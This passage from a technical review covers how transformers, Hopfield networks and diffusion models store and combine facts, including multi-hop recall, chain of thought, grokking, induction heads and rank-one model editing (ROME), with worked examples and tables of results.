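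The other construction stores the final answers in the embeddings. The vector for *Frankenstein* holds the answers to all R^k questions that start from it, arranged as a tree. The first layer uses "author" to select a branch, and the second uses "mother" to select the answer within it, so neither layer looks up Mary Shelley. The MLPs can be small, but each additional hop makes the embeddings about R times as long.

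Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, avoids both drawbacks. Once the model has written "Mary Shelley", her name enters the network again as an ordinary input token, and the weights that retrieved the author can now retrieve her mother. Each embedding only has to hold the R direct answers about its own subject, as in the one-hop case. Writing the name also fixes the mismatched cues, because the next lookup uses the name's input vector instead of its output vector. As long as "Mary Shelley" scores highest, it removes crosstalk too, because the next lookup starts from her exact embedding, however noisy the recalled vector was.

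The constructions have the following sizes for 1,024 subjects and four relations. The last column gives the number of hidden units in the widest layer that look up or select answers.

| Method | Hops | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table in every layer | 2 | 2 | 17 | 4,096 |
| Table in every layer | 4 | 4 | 19 | 4,096 |
| Tree of answers in the embeddings | 2 | 2 | 165 | 160 |
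| Tree of answers in the embeddings | 4 | 4 | 2,567 | 2,560 |
| Chain of thought | 2 | 1 | 58 | 40 |
| Chain of thought | 4 | 1 | 62 | 40 |

To test the prediction, the researchers trained one-layer transformers with 256 dimensions on 2,048 subjects, with up to 16 relations and four hops. Models with learned embeddings that were trained to write out every intermediate answer were almost always right, even with four hops and 16 relations. Models that had to answer directly became much less accurate as hops and relations increased. This fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of embedding size, because both direct constructions need one layer per hop and these models had only one layer.

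Chain of thought may help with more than multi-hop questions. Gekhman and colleagues (2026) observed that it improves factual recall in language models, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* offers repeated lookup as one explanation.

### Facts that training never combines

If the later layers need their own copy of a fact, that copy must be learned during training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested when this happens. They drew 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. The training data also included about seven two-hop statements for every fact, built from only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as individual facts.

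The model had memorized its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of the 95% of facts never exceeded 9.2%. This accuracy became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, a delay that researchers call grokking. On combinations of the other 5% of facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The delay depended on the number of two-hop statements per fact. With 18 per fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished memorizing the training data. Increasing the number of entities while keeping this ratio fixed did not change the delay. Neither change helped the model combine facts that had never been combined in training.

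To see how the model found its answers, Wang and colleagues replaced individual hidden vectors with those from other questions and checked whether the answer changed. The first five layers looked up the intermediate answer, and the last three looked up the final one. If a fact is never the second hop in training, the upper layers don't learn to store it, which explains the failure on the remaining 5%.

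Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, the first four layers shared their weights with the last four, so a fact stored in the lower half was also available in the upper half. This model learned to combine the held-out facts, though much more slowly than the other facts. The other experiment used comparisons, such as which of two people is older. A comparison also needs two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the same layers can do both at once. Here an ordinary transformer generalized to facts it had never seen in a comparison. Its failure on two-hop questions therefore comes from doing the lookups in sequence, not from a general inability to combine facts.

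### Counting the copies

Johnston and colleagues looked for the second copy by measuring how much their models stored. They trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 randomly chosen relations to others. They used each model's loss on two-hop questions to calculate how many bits the model must contain if it stores each fact once, stores each fact twice, or memorizes every answer separately. They checked which of these assumptions gave a result close to 2 bits per parameter.

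For models that answered directly, the two-copy assumption fitted best. Models that used chain of thought stored more than that assumption would allow and came close to the limit for a single copy. The reference of 2 bits per parameter is uncertain, since the researchers' own models reached only about 1.6 on one-hop questions. But the one-copy and two-copy limits differ by nearly a factor of two, so a 20% error in the reference is unlikely to change which assumption fits better.

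Results on held-out questions are consistent with the estimate. The researchers held out of training all two-hop questions that used a particular fact as the first hop, or all that used it as the second, but kept the one-hop question about that fact. Models that answered directly then failed whenever they needed the fact in the missing position. They generalized when only the full question was held out and both facts had appeared in the same positions in other questions. With chain of thought, some models generalized to a fact missing from one position and others did not, although they only had to write out facts they had already learned.

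The evidence is mixed. If a model first finds Mary Shelley and then her mother, a simple classifier, called a probe, should be able to read "Mary Shelley" from the model's hidden vectors. Johnston and colleagues trained such probes and found that the intermediate answer was no easier to read in models that generalized than in models that had memorized every question. Storage estimates and generalization tests can suggest that a model has two copies of the facts, but they do not show where those copies are.

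Some small models failed for a different reason. When people had only four relations, these models memorized each two-hop answer separately and learned almost nothing about the individual facts. Training left them stuck with this solution even though it took about twice as much storage as two copies of every fact, which would have fit. The researchers suspect that memorizing answers reduced the loss faster at first and then used up the space the models needed to learn the facts.

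### More hops need more examples

Longer chains are much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people with 20 relations each. The people formed five groups of 100, and every relation led from one group to the next. The researchers increased the number of training questions in steps until accuracy on new questions exceeded 80%.

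| Hops | Training questions needed | Possible questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 1/8 |

The number of examples needed grew tenfold with each hop, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold. The example counts are upper estimates, because the researchers tried only a few dataset sizes and none below 20,000. The number of combinations mattered more than the length of the chain. When the first two hops could each use one relation instead of 20, four-hop questions needed only 20,000 examples.

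Duplicate storage cannot explain this overhead. Every question started with someone in the first group, so facts about people in the second group were needed only for the second hop. One copy of each fact in the right layer was enough to answer all the questions.

The order of the training data strongly affected how much of it the model needed. A model that began with two-hop questions and moved on to three and then four hops needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million. A model that had the same easier questions mixed in from the start still needed two million. Since the network and the questions were the same in both cases, the difference must come from how training finds a solution. With the gradual schedule, the model learned the first lookup in its early layers and then added later lookups on top.

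Yao and colleagues also found that the trained model worked through the chain layer by layer. Changing the first intermediate answer had the strongest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later answers depended on deeper layers. They proved that some sets of relations require at least

L ≥ k / (8bdH)

layers, where b is the number of bits per number, d the width and H the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the person at the start of the chain. For the smallest GPT-2 at 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The case for roughly one lookup after another across the layers rests on the experiment rather than on this bound.

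### Second hops that come too late

Pretrained models also seem to do the lookups in order. For *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tested six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer without the starting entity or the first relation. To read a hidden vector, they inserted it into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents.

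In questions like the *Frankenstein* one, this method can reveal Mary Shelley in the vector at the end of "the author of Frankenstein". When a model answered correctly, the intermediate answer was readable there in 46% to 75% of cases, usually in the early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token of the question. When a model knew both facts but failed to combine them, the intermediate answer was still readable in 41% to 78% of cases, so many of these failures must occur after the first lookup has succeeded.

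Biran and colleagues suggest that the first lookup sometimes finishes so late that the remaining layers don't contain the second fact. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The difference was smaller in three of the other models and reversed in two.

In a stronger test, the researchers took a hidden vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and reran the model from there. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer. This result is expected if the earlier layers hold facts that the later ones lack. However, a model with 32 layers has almost 500 such pairs, and a question counted as repaired if any of them worked. Some repairs may be due to chance, and the extra processing may help for reasons other than access to a missing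 fact.

Models do not always use the intermediate answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* cites Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) among the evidence that language models use both step-by-step lookups and more direct routes from question to answer. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A direct route works like a separate stored entry for the whole question, which is feasible for the few combinations that come up often in text. A correct answer to a familiar question therefore does not show that the model can combine any two facts it knows.

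### When both facts are new

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts so that the models could not already know the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without chain of thought. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts.

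All four models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them with chain of thought. Without it, their accuracy on the 243 chains was no better than chance. Wang and colleagues found the same failure in much smaller models for facts that never appear in combinations.

If the order of the layers were the only problem, the model should have answered about half the questions correctly, because random placement would put the first fact in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. Balesni and colleagues then forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into its early layers and the second facts into later ones. Accuracy remained at chance, so having a copy of the second fact in a later layer is not sufficient. The mismatch between output and input vectors could explain why, and the researchers propose a similar explanation. They also tried to train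 the model to make its hidden vector resemble the intermediate answer. It learned this for the training questions but not for new ones, so they could not tell whether a better cue would have helped.

The same model did better in two other settings. When both facts appeared in the same training document, it answered some of the two-hop questions. It may have done so without combining the facts, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the model link the two directly. In the second setting, the researchers taught the model new facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked about the language's creator. The model had learned about the creator in pretraining, where no document could have linked that creator to the fictional person, so it couldn't use the same shortcut. Without chain of thought, it answered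 about 20% of these questions correctly, compared with about 65% of questions about the real facts alone.

Lookup-table storage explains why a fact learned in one position is not automatically available in another, but two-hop recall is still possible. Pretraining text mentions a well-known fact in many contexts, which may give the later layers a usable copy of it, while fine-tuning on isolated sentences may not. Balesni and colleagues did not test this explanation, but differences in learning rate, number of passes or paraphrasing did not account for the gap between the two settings. When they compared larger models on real facts, accuracy was still lower without chain of thought, though this difference may shrink with scale. Some of that improvement could come from memorized answers rather than better composition.

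## Models that pass from memorization to generalization

A memory can respond correctly to items it never stored if they share structure with the items it did store. Researchers call this generalization, but the word means something different in each model. In a Hopfield network, it means that an unstored state, such as a feature shared by many patterns or a new combination of features, becomes an attractor. In an image generator, it means producing a valid image that is not a copy of a training image. In a small transformer, it means applying a copying rule to a pair of tokens that appears only in the current text.

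### Hopfield networks whose patterns share features

Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, kept the Hebbian rule and changed only the patterns. They drew F random features, each a list of d values of −1 or +1, and built every pattern from them:

x_i = sign(c_1 f_i(1) + … + c_F f_i(F))

Here f_i(k) is the value of feature k at unit i. The coefficients c are Gaussian random numbers, drawn separately for each pattern. The network stores the patterns and never receives the features themselves.

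What it can recall depends on the number of patterns and the number of features.

| Patterns stored | Attractors if F is below 0.138d | Attractors if F is above 0.138d |
|---|---|---|
| Few | The stored patterns | The stored patterns |
| More than the storage limit | Spin-glass states | Spin-glass states |
| Many more | The features | Spin-glass states |

With few patterns, this model behaves like an ordinary Hopfield network, except that its storage limit is below 0.138d because patterns that share features interfere more with each other. Past that limit, recall collapses as usual. But if there are few enough features, adding still more patterns makes each feature an attractor.

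The weights explain why. The weight between units i and j is proportional to the average of x_i x_j over the stored patterns. Coefficients of different features are independent, so the terms that mix two features average out. With many patterns, this leaves

average of x_i x_j ≈ (2/π) (1/F) Σ_k f_i(k) f_j(k)

Apart from a constant factor, this is the weight matrix of a Hopfield network that stores the F features. The classical limit of 0.138d therefore applies to the features, and if F exceeds this limit, no amount of data can make them attractors.

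### Why unseen mixtures become stable

Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, kept adding patterns to such networks, mostly patterns with only a few features each. After the features had become attractors, the stored patterns became stable again. Storing more patterns was unlikely to have restored the network's memory of individual ones, so the researchers also tested new patterns made from the same features and found that these were stable too.

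These simulations used 32,000 units and started the network exactly at the test pattern. They therefore show that the network does not change an unseen pattern, but not how much corruption it can correct. A replica calculation that treats the mixtures as local energy minima predicted the transitions accurately.

Crosstalk explains the order of events. Suppose the state is one of the features, and leave out the sign function in the definition of the patterns. The field at unit i is then about

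h_i ≈ (N/F) [f_i + noise of size √(F/d) + noise of size √(F/N)]

plus a term of the size of the two noises multiplied together. The first noise comes from overlaps between features, and the second from chance correlations between their coefficients in a limited sample of patterns. For 1,000 units and 20 features, the first is about 0.14 however many patterns the network stores. The second falls from 0.45 with 100 patterns to 0.04 with 10,000. More data therefore removes the sampling noise but leaves the crosstalk between features.

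For a mixture of L features, the first noise grows to √(LF/d). The number of features F can therefore grow in proportion to d if each mixture contains only a few features, but only as √d if each contains all of them. Simulations by Kalaj and colleagues agree with both predictions and also show that mixtures of more features need more stored patterns before they become stable.

These mixtures correspond to the false memories of the classical Hopfield network, with features in place of patterns, but here they are valid new examples rather than errors. With unlimited data, the classical limits still apply, so mixtures of three are stable only if F is below about 0.03d.

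This does not exceed the network's information capacity, because the mixtures are all generated from a small set of features. With 20 features and 1,000 units, there are 4,560 mixtures of three features, counting each mixture and its reversal as one. As unrelated patterns, these mixtures would contain about 4.6 million bits, but the 20 features contain only 20,000.

### Diffusion models as memories

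A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat its training as storage and its generation as an attempt at recall. Suppose the model learned the training set exactly. If v is the variance of the noise at the current step, the energy of an image x would be

E(x) = −2v ln Σ_k exp(−|x − x(k)|² / 2v)

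where the sum runs over the training images x(k). This is the energy of a dense associative memory with an inverse temperature of β = 1/2v. Generation lowers v, so it raises β as it proceeds.

While noise remains, two training images less than 2√v apart share a single energy minimum halfway between them, like a metastable state in softmax retrieval. Pham and colleagues call this a spurious state. But as v approaches zero, any two different images separate again, and the exact energy has minima only at the training images. If a finished image is new, the network that generated it has therefore not reproduced this energy exactly. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes an idealised network, and they rely on experiments to show that its predictions extend to real ones.

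The simplest experiment used training points on a unit circle. With two points, the model's energy had minima at those points. With nine, it also had minima where there was no training point. With 1,000, the model's samples lay all around the circle. In the limit of infinitely many points and little noise, the energy at distance R from the centre is about (R − 1)², so it is equally low everywhere on the circle.

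The main experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and photographs of churches (LSUN-Church). For each dataset, the researchers trained models on 38 training sets of different sizes, from two images to the full collection. For each model, they then generated four times as many images as its training set contained and sorted them by their nearest neighbours.

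| Type of sample | Close match in the training set | Close match among the other generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Yes | Not required |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalized | No | No |

Models trained on small datasets produced mostly memorized samples, and those trained on large datasets produced mostly generalized ones. Spurious samples were most common at intermediate dataset sizes. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although every similar training image had two sleeves or none. For CIFAR-10, about 4% of samples were spurious near the peak. This share rose to 6% when the researchers generated twice as many images, because a larger collection contains more duplicates. The researchers also set the thresholds for a close match partly by eye, so the height of the peak is less certain than its existence.

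The researchers also made two measurements that did not depend on counting duplicates. In the first, they added noise to each sample and tested how much the model could remove and still return to the same image. Memorized samples withstood the most noise, followed by spurious and then generalized ones. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, adds that the basins of memorized samples shrink towards the size of the spurious ones as the training set grows. In the second measurement, the energy was generally more sharply curved around memorized and spurious samples than around generalized ones, though not clearly at every training-set size. A few hand-picked images from Stable Diffusion, a large text-to-image model, showed the same ordering, but they cannot show how common spurious states are in such a model.

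Text models show a similar transition. In *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that generate text by repeatedly correcting randomly replaced tokens. With little training data, the models restored damaged training sentences but altered even the intact words of unseen ones. As the training data grew, the models recovered training sentences less well and unseen ones better, until the two rates met. This shows that the models had come to treat training and unseen sentences alike, but it doesn't show that they had stored every valid sentence. After the transition, they still replaced some words of damaged sentences with others.

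These transformers have no energy function, so the Hopfield argument for attractors does not apply to them. Pham and colleagues show that training a simplified network to predict each token from the others is enough to create basins of attraction. Each update adds Hebbian products weighted by the remaining error, as in a matrix that stores pairs.

### A copying rule made of stored pairs

The transformer that Bietti and colleagues studied has to learn both fixed associations and a rule. Its training sequences are 256 characters long and mostly follow the character-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters. Within a sequence, each trigger is always followed by the same character, which is drawn at random for that sequence. If "b" follows the trigger "a" early in a sequence, the model should predict "b" after every later "a" in that sequence, but in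 the next sequence "a" may be followed by "s".

A two-layer transformer predicted these characters with more than 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. The two-layer model had formed an induction head, a pair of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

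To see how the weights store this rule, the researchers froze the embeddings at random values and trained only a few matrices. Three outer-product memories are enough for the induction head:

W_K¹ = Σ_t p_t p_{t−1}ᵀ

W_K² = Σ_k e_k (A e_k)ᵀ

W_O² = Σ_k u_k (B e_k)ᵀ

Here p_t is the vector for position t, and e_k and u_k are the embedding and unembedding of token k. The fixed random matrices A and B map an embedding to a vector nearly orthogonal to it, which works as a separate label for the same token.

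In the sequence "… a b … a", the first layer's W_K¹ links each position to the one before it, so the position of "b" receives the label A e_a, meaning "the previous token was a". In the second layer, W_K² links the final "a" to that label, so the final "a" attends to the position of "b". The frozen value matrix converts the embedding of "b" to B e_b, and W_O² turns this into the output vector for "b". A separate feed-forward matrix stores the ordinary character pairs.

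Bietti and colleagues tested each attention memory with a recall probe, which measures the share of intended pairs that the matrix recalls under top-1 retrieval. They tested the feed-forward matrix by comparing its predictions with the true pair frequencies.

The model learned the common character pairs first and the induction head more slowly. Within the induction head, it learned the output memory W_O² first, then W_K², then W_K¹. Freezing W_O² for the first 300 steps kept the attention matrices from learning anything in that time. But W_O² could learn its pairs while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence. After a trigger has appeared once, the correct answer is certain to be somewhere in the text, whereas other characters are no more common than usual. Averaged over many sequences, this small excess is enough to identify the right pairs. In a simplified setting with unlimited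 data, one gradient step on each matrix, in the order W_O², W_K², W_K¹, provably produces the induction head.

The copying rule extends to new combinations of known tokens, but not to tokens the memory has never stored. With 65 characters, W_K² and W_O² need only about 65 pairs each to handle all 4,225 combinations of trigger and answer. But the head cannot match a token that has no entry in W_K². It worked for any repeated character only when the triggers varied during training. When the triggers stayed the same, it worked only for those triggers.

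### Common associations that compete with the rule

The feed-forward memory and the induction head both add to the final scores, so they can raise the scores of different answers. In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) created such a conflict by replacing the character after a trigger with one fixed generic token half the time. In ordinary English, "the" is the generic token after words such as "in" and "to".

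The trained model predicted the generic token about half the time, matching the training data. Removing the second layer's MLP raised the probability of the correct character to about 98%. The MLP had stored the generic token, while the attention head had learned to attend only to correct tokens.

The model also stored the generic answer first during training. After one gradient step in a simplified model, the feed-forward layer's preference for the generic token is proportional to that token's frequency. The attention layer's preference is smaller by a factor of the vocabulary size, and far more examples are needed to distinguish it from sampling noise.

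A model without an MLP has to store both cue-specific answers and the generic token in one value matrix, where they end up in different singular directions. Suppose there are two cues, each followed by its own answer 70% of the time and by the generic token 30% of the time, and all embeddings are orthonormal. If training from zero has raised the logit of each correct answer 10 above that of the other cue's answer, the matrix has singular values of 10 and 4.8. The larger component separates the two cues, and the smaller one holds what they have in common.

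| | Correct answer | Other cue's answer | Generic token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, full matrix | 3.6 | −6.4 | 2.8 |
| Probability | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Score without the smaller component | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Probability | 99.3% | 0% | 0.7% |

Chen and colleagues proved that the generic token's probability in the reduced matrix keeps falling towards zero with further training, although the full matrix still predicts the token at the trained rate.

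Removing small singular components can have a similar effect in pretrained models. The researchers applied LASER, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, to MLP matrices in Pythia-1B, an open language model. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 50% to 3%, and that of "Spain" rose from 8% to 30%. The full model had continued with "the north of Spain", so truncation made a different kind of continuation more likely rather than correcting an error.

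Truncation improved accuracy on school mathematics problems when the prompt contained one or two worked examples. With one example, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 rose from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight, it fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The small components therefore also contain information that the models use.

### Whether overload causes generalization

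Morris and colleagues found that language models begin to generalize when their training text contains more information than they can store. To separate memorization from generalization, they compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the smaller model gives a training passage a higher probability than the reference does, they count the difference, in bits, as unintended memorization. They attribute whatever the reference predicts equally well to general knowledge of language.

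As the amount of training text grew, unintended memorization rose until the model was full and then declined. Near that point, the loss on unseen text showed double descent, rising and then falling again. This pattern suggests that a full memory forces a model to replace individual examples with reusable rules.

Overload alone is not enough to produce generalization, however. When the same researchers used random sequences, storage levelled off and generalization did not follow, because there was no rule to learn. The Hopfield network likewise loses unrelated patterns permanently, and shared features do not prevent this if there are too many of them.

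A larger dataset fills the memory, but it also provides more evidence about the shared structure. In the Hopfield network, features emerge because sampling noise falls as √(F/N), which would happen even if the network could still store every individual pattern. Dataset size alone therefore cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Changing the size of the model while keeping the data fixed is a better test, and here capacity does affect the transition. The CIFAR-10 diffusion models of Pham and colleagues produced the most spurious samples at 2,568 training images with 8.9 million parameters, and at 5,862 images with 35.7 million. For the church photographs, a fourfold increase in parameters moved the peak only from about 4,900 images to 6,100. The number of images at the peak does not grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The larger text diffusion models also needed more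 data before they generalized.

Generalization can also occur without overload. The two-hop transformer of Wang and colleagues generalized long after it had memorized its training data, with no change in the data. The induction head also develops on a stream of fresh sequences whose trigger pairs change each time, so storing those pairs would not help. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes the outcome as a competition between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize. On this view, limited capacity favours the general rule only if the model can learn it before training settles on another solution. Some of the small two-hop models of Johnston and colleagues never learned the rule and continued to rely on separately memorized answers.

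## Testing the account on pretrained language models

Researchers can test the predictions of associative memory models about a pretrained language model's weights and errors, but they cannot compare its capacity with the limits for random pairs because nobody has a list of the facts it stores.

| Prediction | Verdict | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP weights pair cues with matching outputs | Mixed | Attention heads also store facts |
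| Adding one outer product changes a fact | Supported | The edit overrides the fact without altering where it is stored |
| Similar facts interfere | Supported for edits, untested for facts learned in pretraining | Edits also disturb the model's internal vectors |
| Models recall frequent facts better | Supported, but the cause is untested | Frequent facts appear in more varied wording |
| Subject vectors contain the answers | Correlational support only | The probe guesses from the type of name |
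| Context can divert recall | Supported | Attention copies words from the prompt |

### Keys and values in trained MLPs

The first three studies here, from 2020 to 2023, are the history of the hypothesis. For an input x, an MLP outputs

Σ_i f(k_i·x) v_i

where f is the nonlinear function, and k_i and v_i are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit i. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called k_i a key and v_i a value. They examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 hidden units per layer. For 160 of these units, graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated the unit most, and they found at least one recurring pattern for every unit. One unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows.

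The values were harder to interpret. The researchers scored each value against the unembedding vectors and checked whether the top-scoring token was the one that followed the passage that most activated the unit. The two tokens almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though that is thousands of times the chance rate of 0.0004%.

A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's units. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single unit. This suggests that the layer spreads its associations over many units, as an outer-product memory does, instead of keeping one fact in each. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, describes a possible reason from Zhong and colleagues (2025), who suspect that the imprecise matching of the ReLU function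 encourages unrelated facts to share keys.

Later work also describes the MLP as a key-value memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares MLP units with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activations into interpretable parts. But an interpretable unit doesn't necessarily store a fact, so this comparison doesn't show where a model stores facts such as the capital of France.

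### Tracing a fact through the network

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden vectors that carry a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. They first ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts for 1,000 facts it could recall, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. In the second run, they added noise to the subject's embeddings, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden vector from the first run. If the probability recovers, that vector carries information about the answer.

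Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the MLP outputs at that token over ten neighbouring layers raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention outputs. Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so the information seems to build up over several layers. GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) showed a similar pattern, although attention mattered more in their first layers.

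*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information reaches the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking that position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect coming from earlier layers.

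They also scored the vector at the subject's last token against the vocabulary. In the upper layers, nearly half of its top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Early MLPs had supplied most of this information. In about 70% of predictions, attention heads then extracted the answer, and the weights of these heads often linked subjects to answers directly. MLP and attention layers therefore both seem to store associations, as in the one-layer transformers that learn facts with or without an MLP.

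### Deriving the rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of an MLP as a linear memory. Its cues are whole vectors of hidden activations, not single units. If the account is right, it should be possible to insert a fact by calculation. Suppose W is the matrix that minimises the squared error on stored pairs of cues k_i and outputs v_i. Setting the gradient to zero gives

WC = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ, where C = Σ_i k_i k_iᵀ

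Here C is the covariance of the cues (without subtracting their mean). The edited matrix W′ should return a new output v* for the cue k* and otherwise keep the squared error as small as possible. At a minimum with this constraint, the gradient is no longer zero but must equal an outer product Λk*ᵀ, for some vector Λ:

W′C − Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ = Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. The condition W′k* = v* then determines Λ, which gives

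W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit is a single outer product, or a matrix of rank one, so Meng and colleagues called the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). For any other cue k, it changes the output by p(v* − Wk*), where

p = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is the crosstalk as a share of the intended change. A plain outer product has no C⁻¹, so its share is the overlap k*·k divided by k*·k*.

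Suppose a memory holds nine cues at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the new cue is (0.6, 0.8). C then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Edit | Crosstalk at each common cue | Crosstalk at the rare cue | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outer product | 60% | 80% | 3.88 |
| With the covariance | 10% | 118% | 1.47 |

The covariance reduces the total damage by steering the edit away from directions that many cues share, but this increases crosstalk for the rare cue.

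Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. They computed k* by averaging the hidden activations at the subject's last token over 50 random contexts. They found v* by gradient descent, searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer while still describing the subject the same way.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested its editing method on false statements, such as one that gives Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and restored the model between edits. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. In GPT-J, the figures were 99.9% and 99.1%. The edits work in only one direction, so teaching a model a new location for a landmark does not teach it that the location has this landmark.

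An added outer product can therefore change a fact in a working language model, but this is weak evidence about how training stored the original fact. Any matrix is the best fit to the outputs it already produces, so the formula applies whatever W contains, and the search for v* selects a vector that is known to work. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) also stresses that the edit is added to the old association, which remains in the weights.

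### Editing where the fact is not

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, but the editing method ROME could still change them. Its average success score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last.

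The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. In layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. Edit scores near 100% leave little variation for tracing to explain, but the result also held for paraphrases and for effects on similar subjects. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

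They explain this by proposing that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so. Because the layers' outputs add up, a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh the rest. The outer-product account allows for this because it doesn't tie a pair to one particular matrix. But a successful edit is then not evidence that the fact was stored in the layer that researchers edited.

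### Interference between edited facts

Crosstalk should be worse for similar facts, and single edits show a small effect of this kind. On prompts about subjects similar to the edited one, GPT-J preferred the correct answer 83.0% of the time before an edit and 78.9% afterwards. For GPT-2 XL, the share fell from 78.1% to 75.4%. On a separate test with unrelated facts, GPT-2 XL's accuracy was 24.2% both before and after. The contrast is only rough because the two tests use different measures and Meng and colleagues consider the second one insensitive.

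*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the formula to a series of edits. Each edit adds its own crosstalk to every other cue, so the earliest edits degrade most. The paper also measured p between facts in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and three generations of Llama. In every layer, most values were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Overlap was weaker in larger models, which fits the idea that wider networks have more room to keep cues apart.

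Hu and colleagues conclude that this overlap is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails, and that its effects grow in proportion to the number of edits. That growth rate requires the contributions to have the same sign. If their signs are random, the total grows only as the square root of the number of edits.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the damage from ROME edits to a diffusion language model did not grow steadily with the number of edits. Performance on unrelated examples fell from 100% after one edit to about 67% after ten, but was about 73% after 100. The edits still worked about 99% of the time after 100 edits.

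### Thousands of edits

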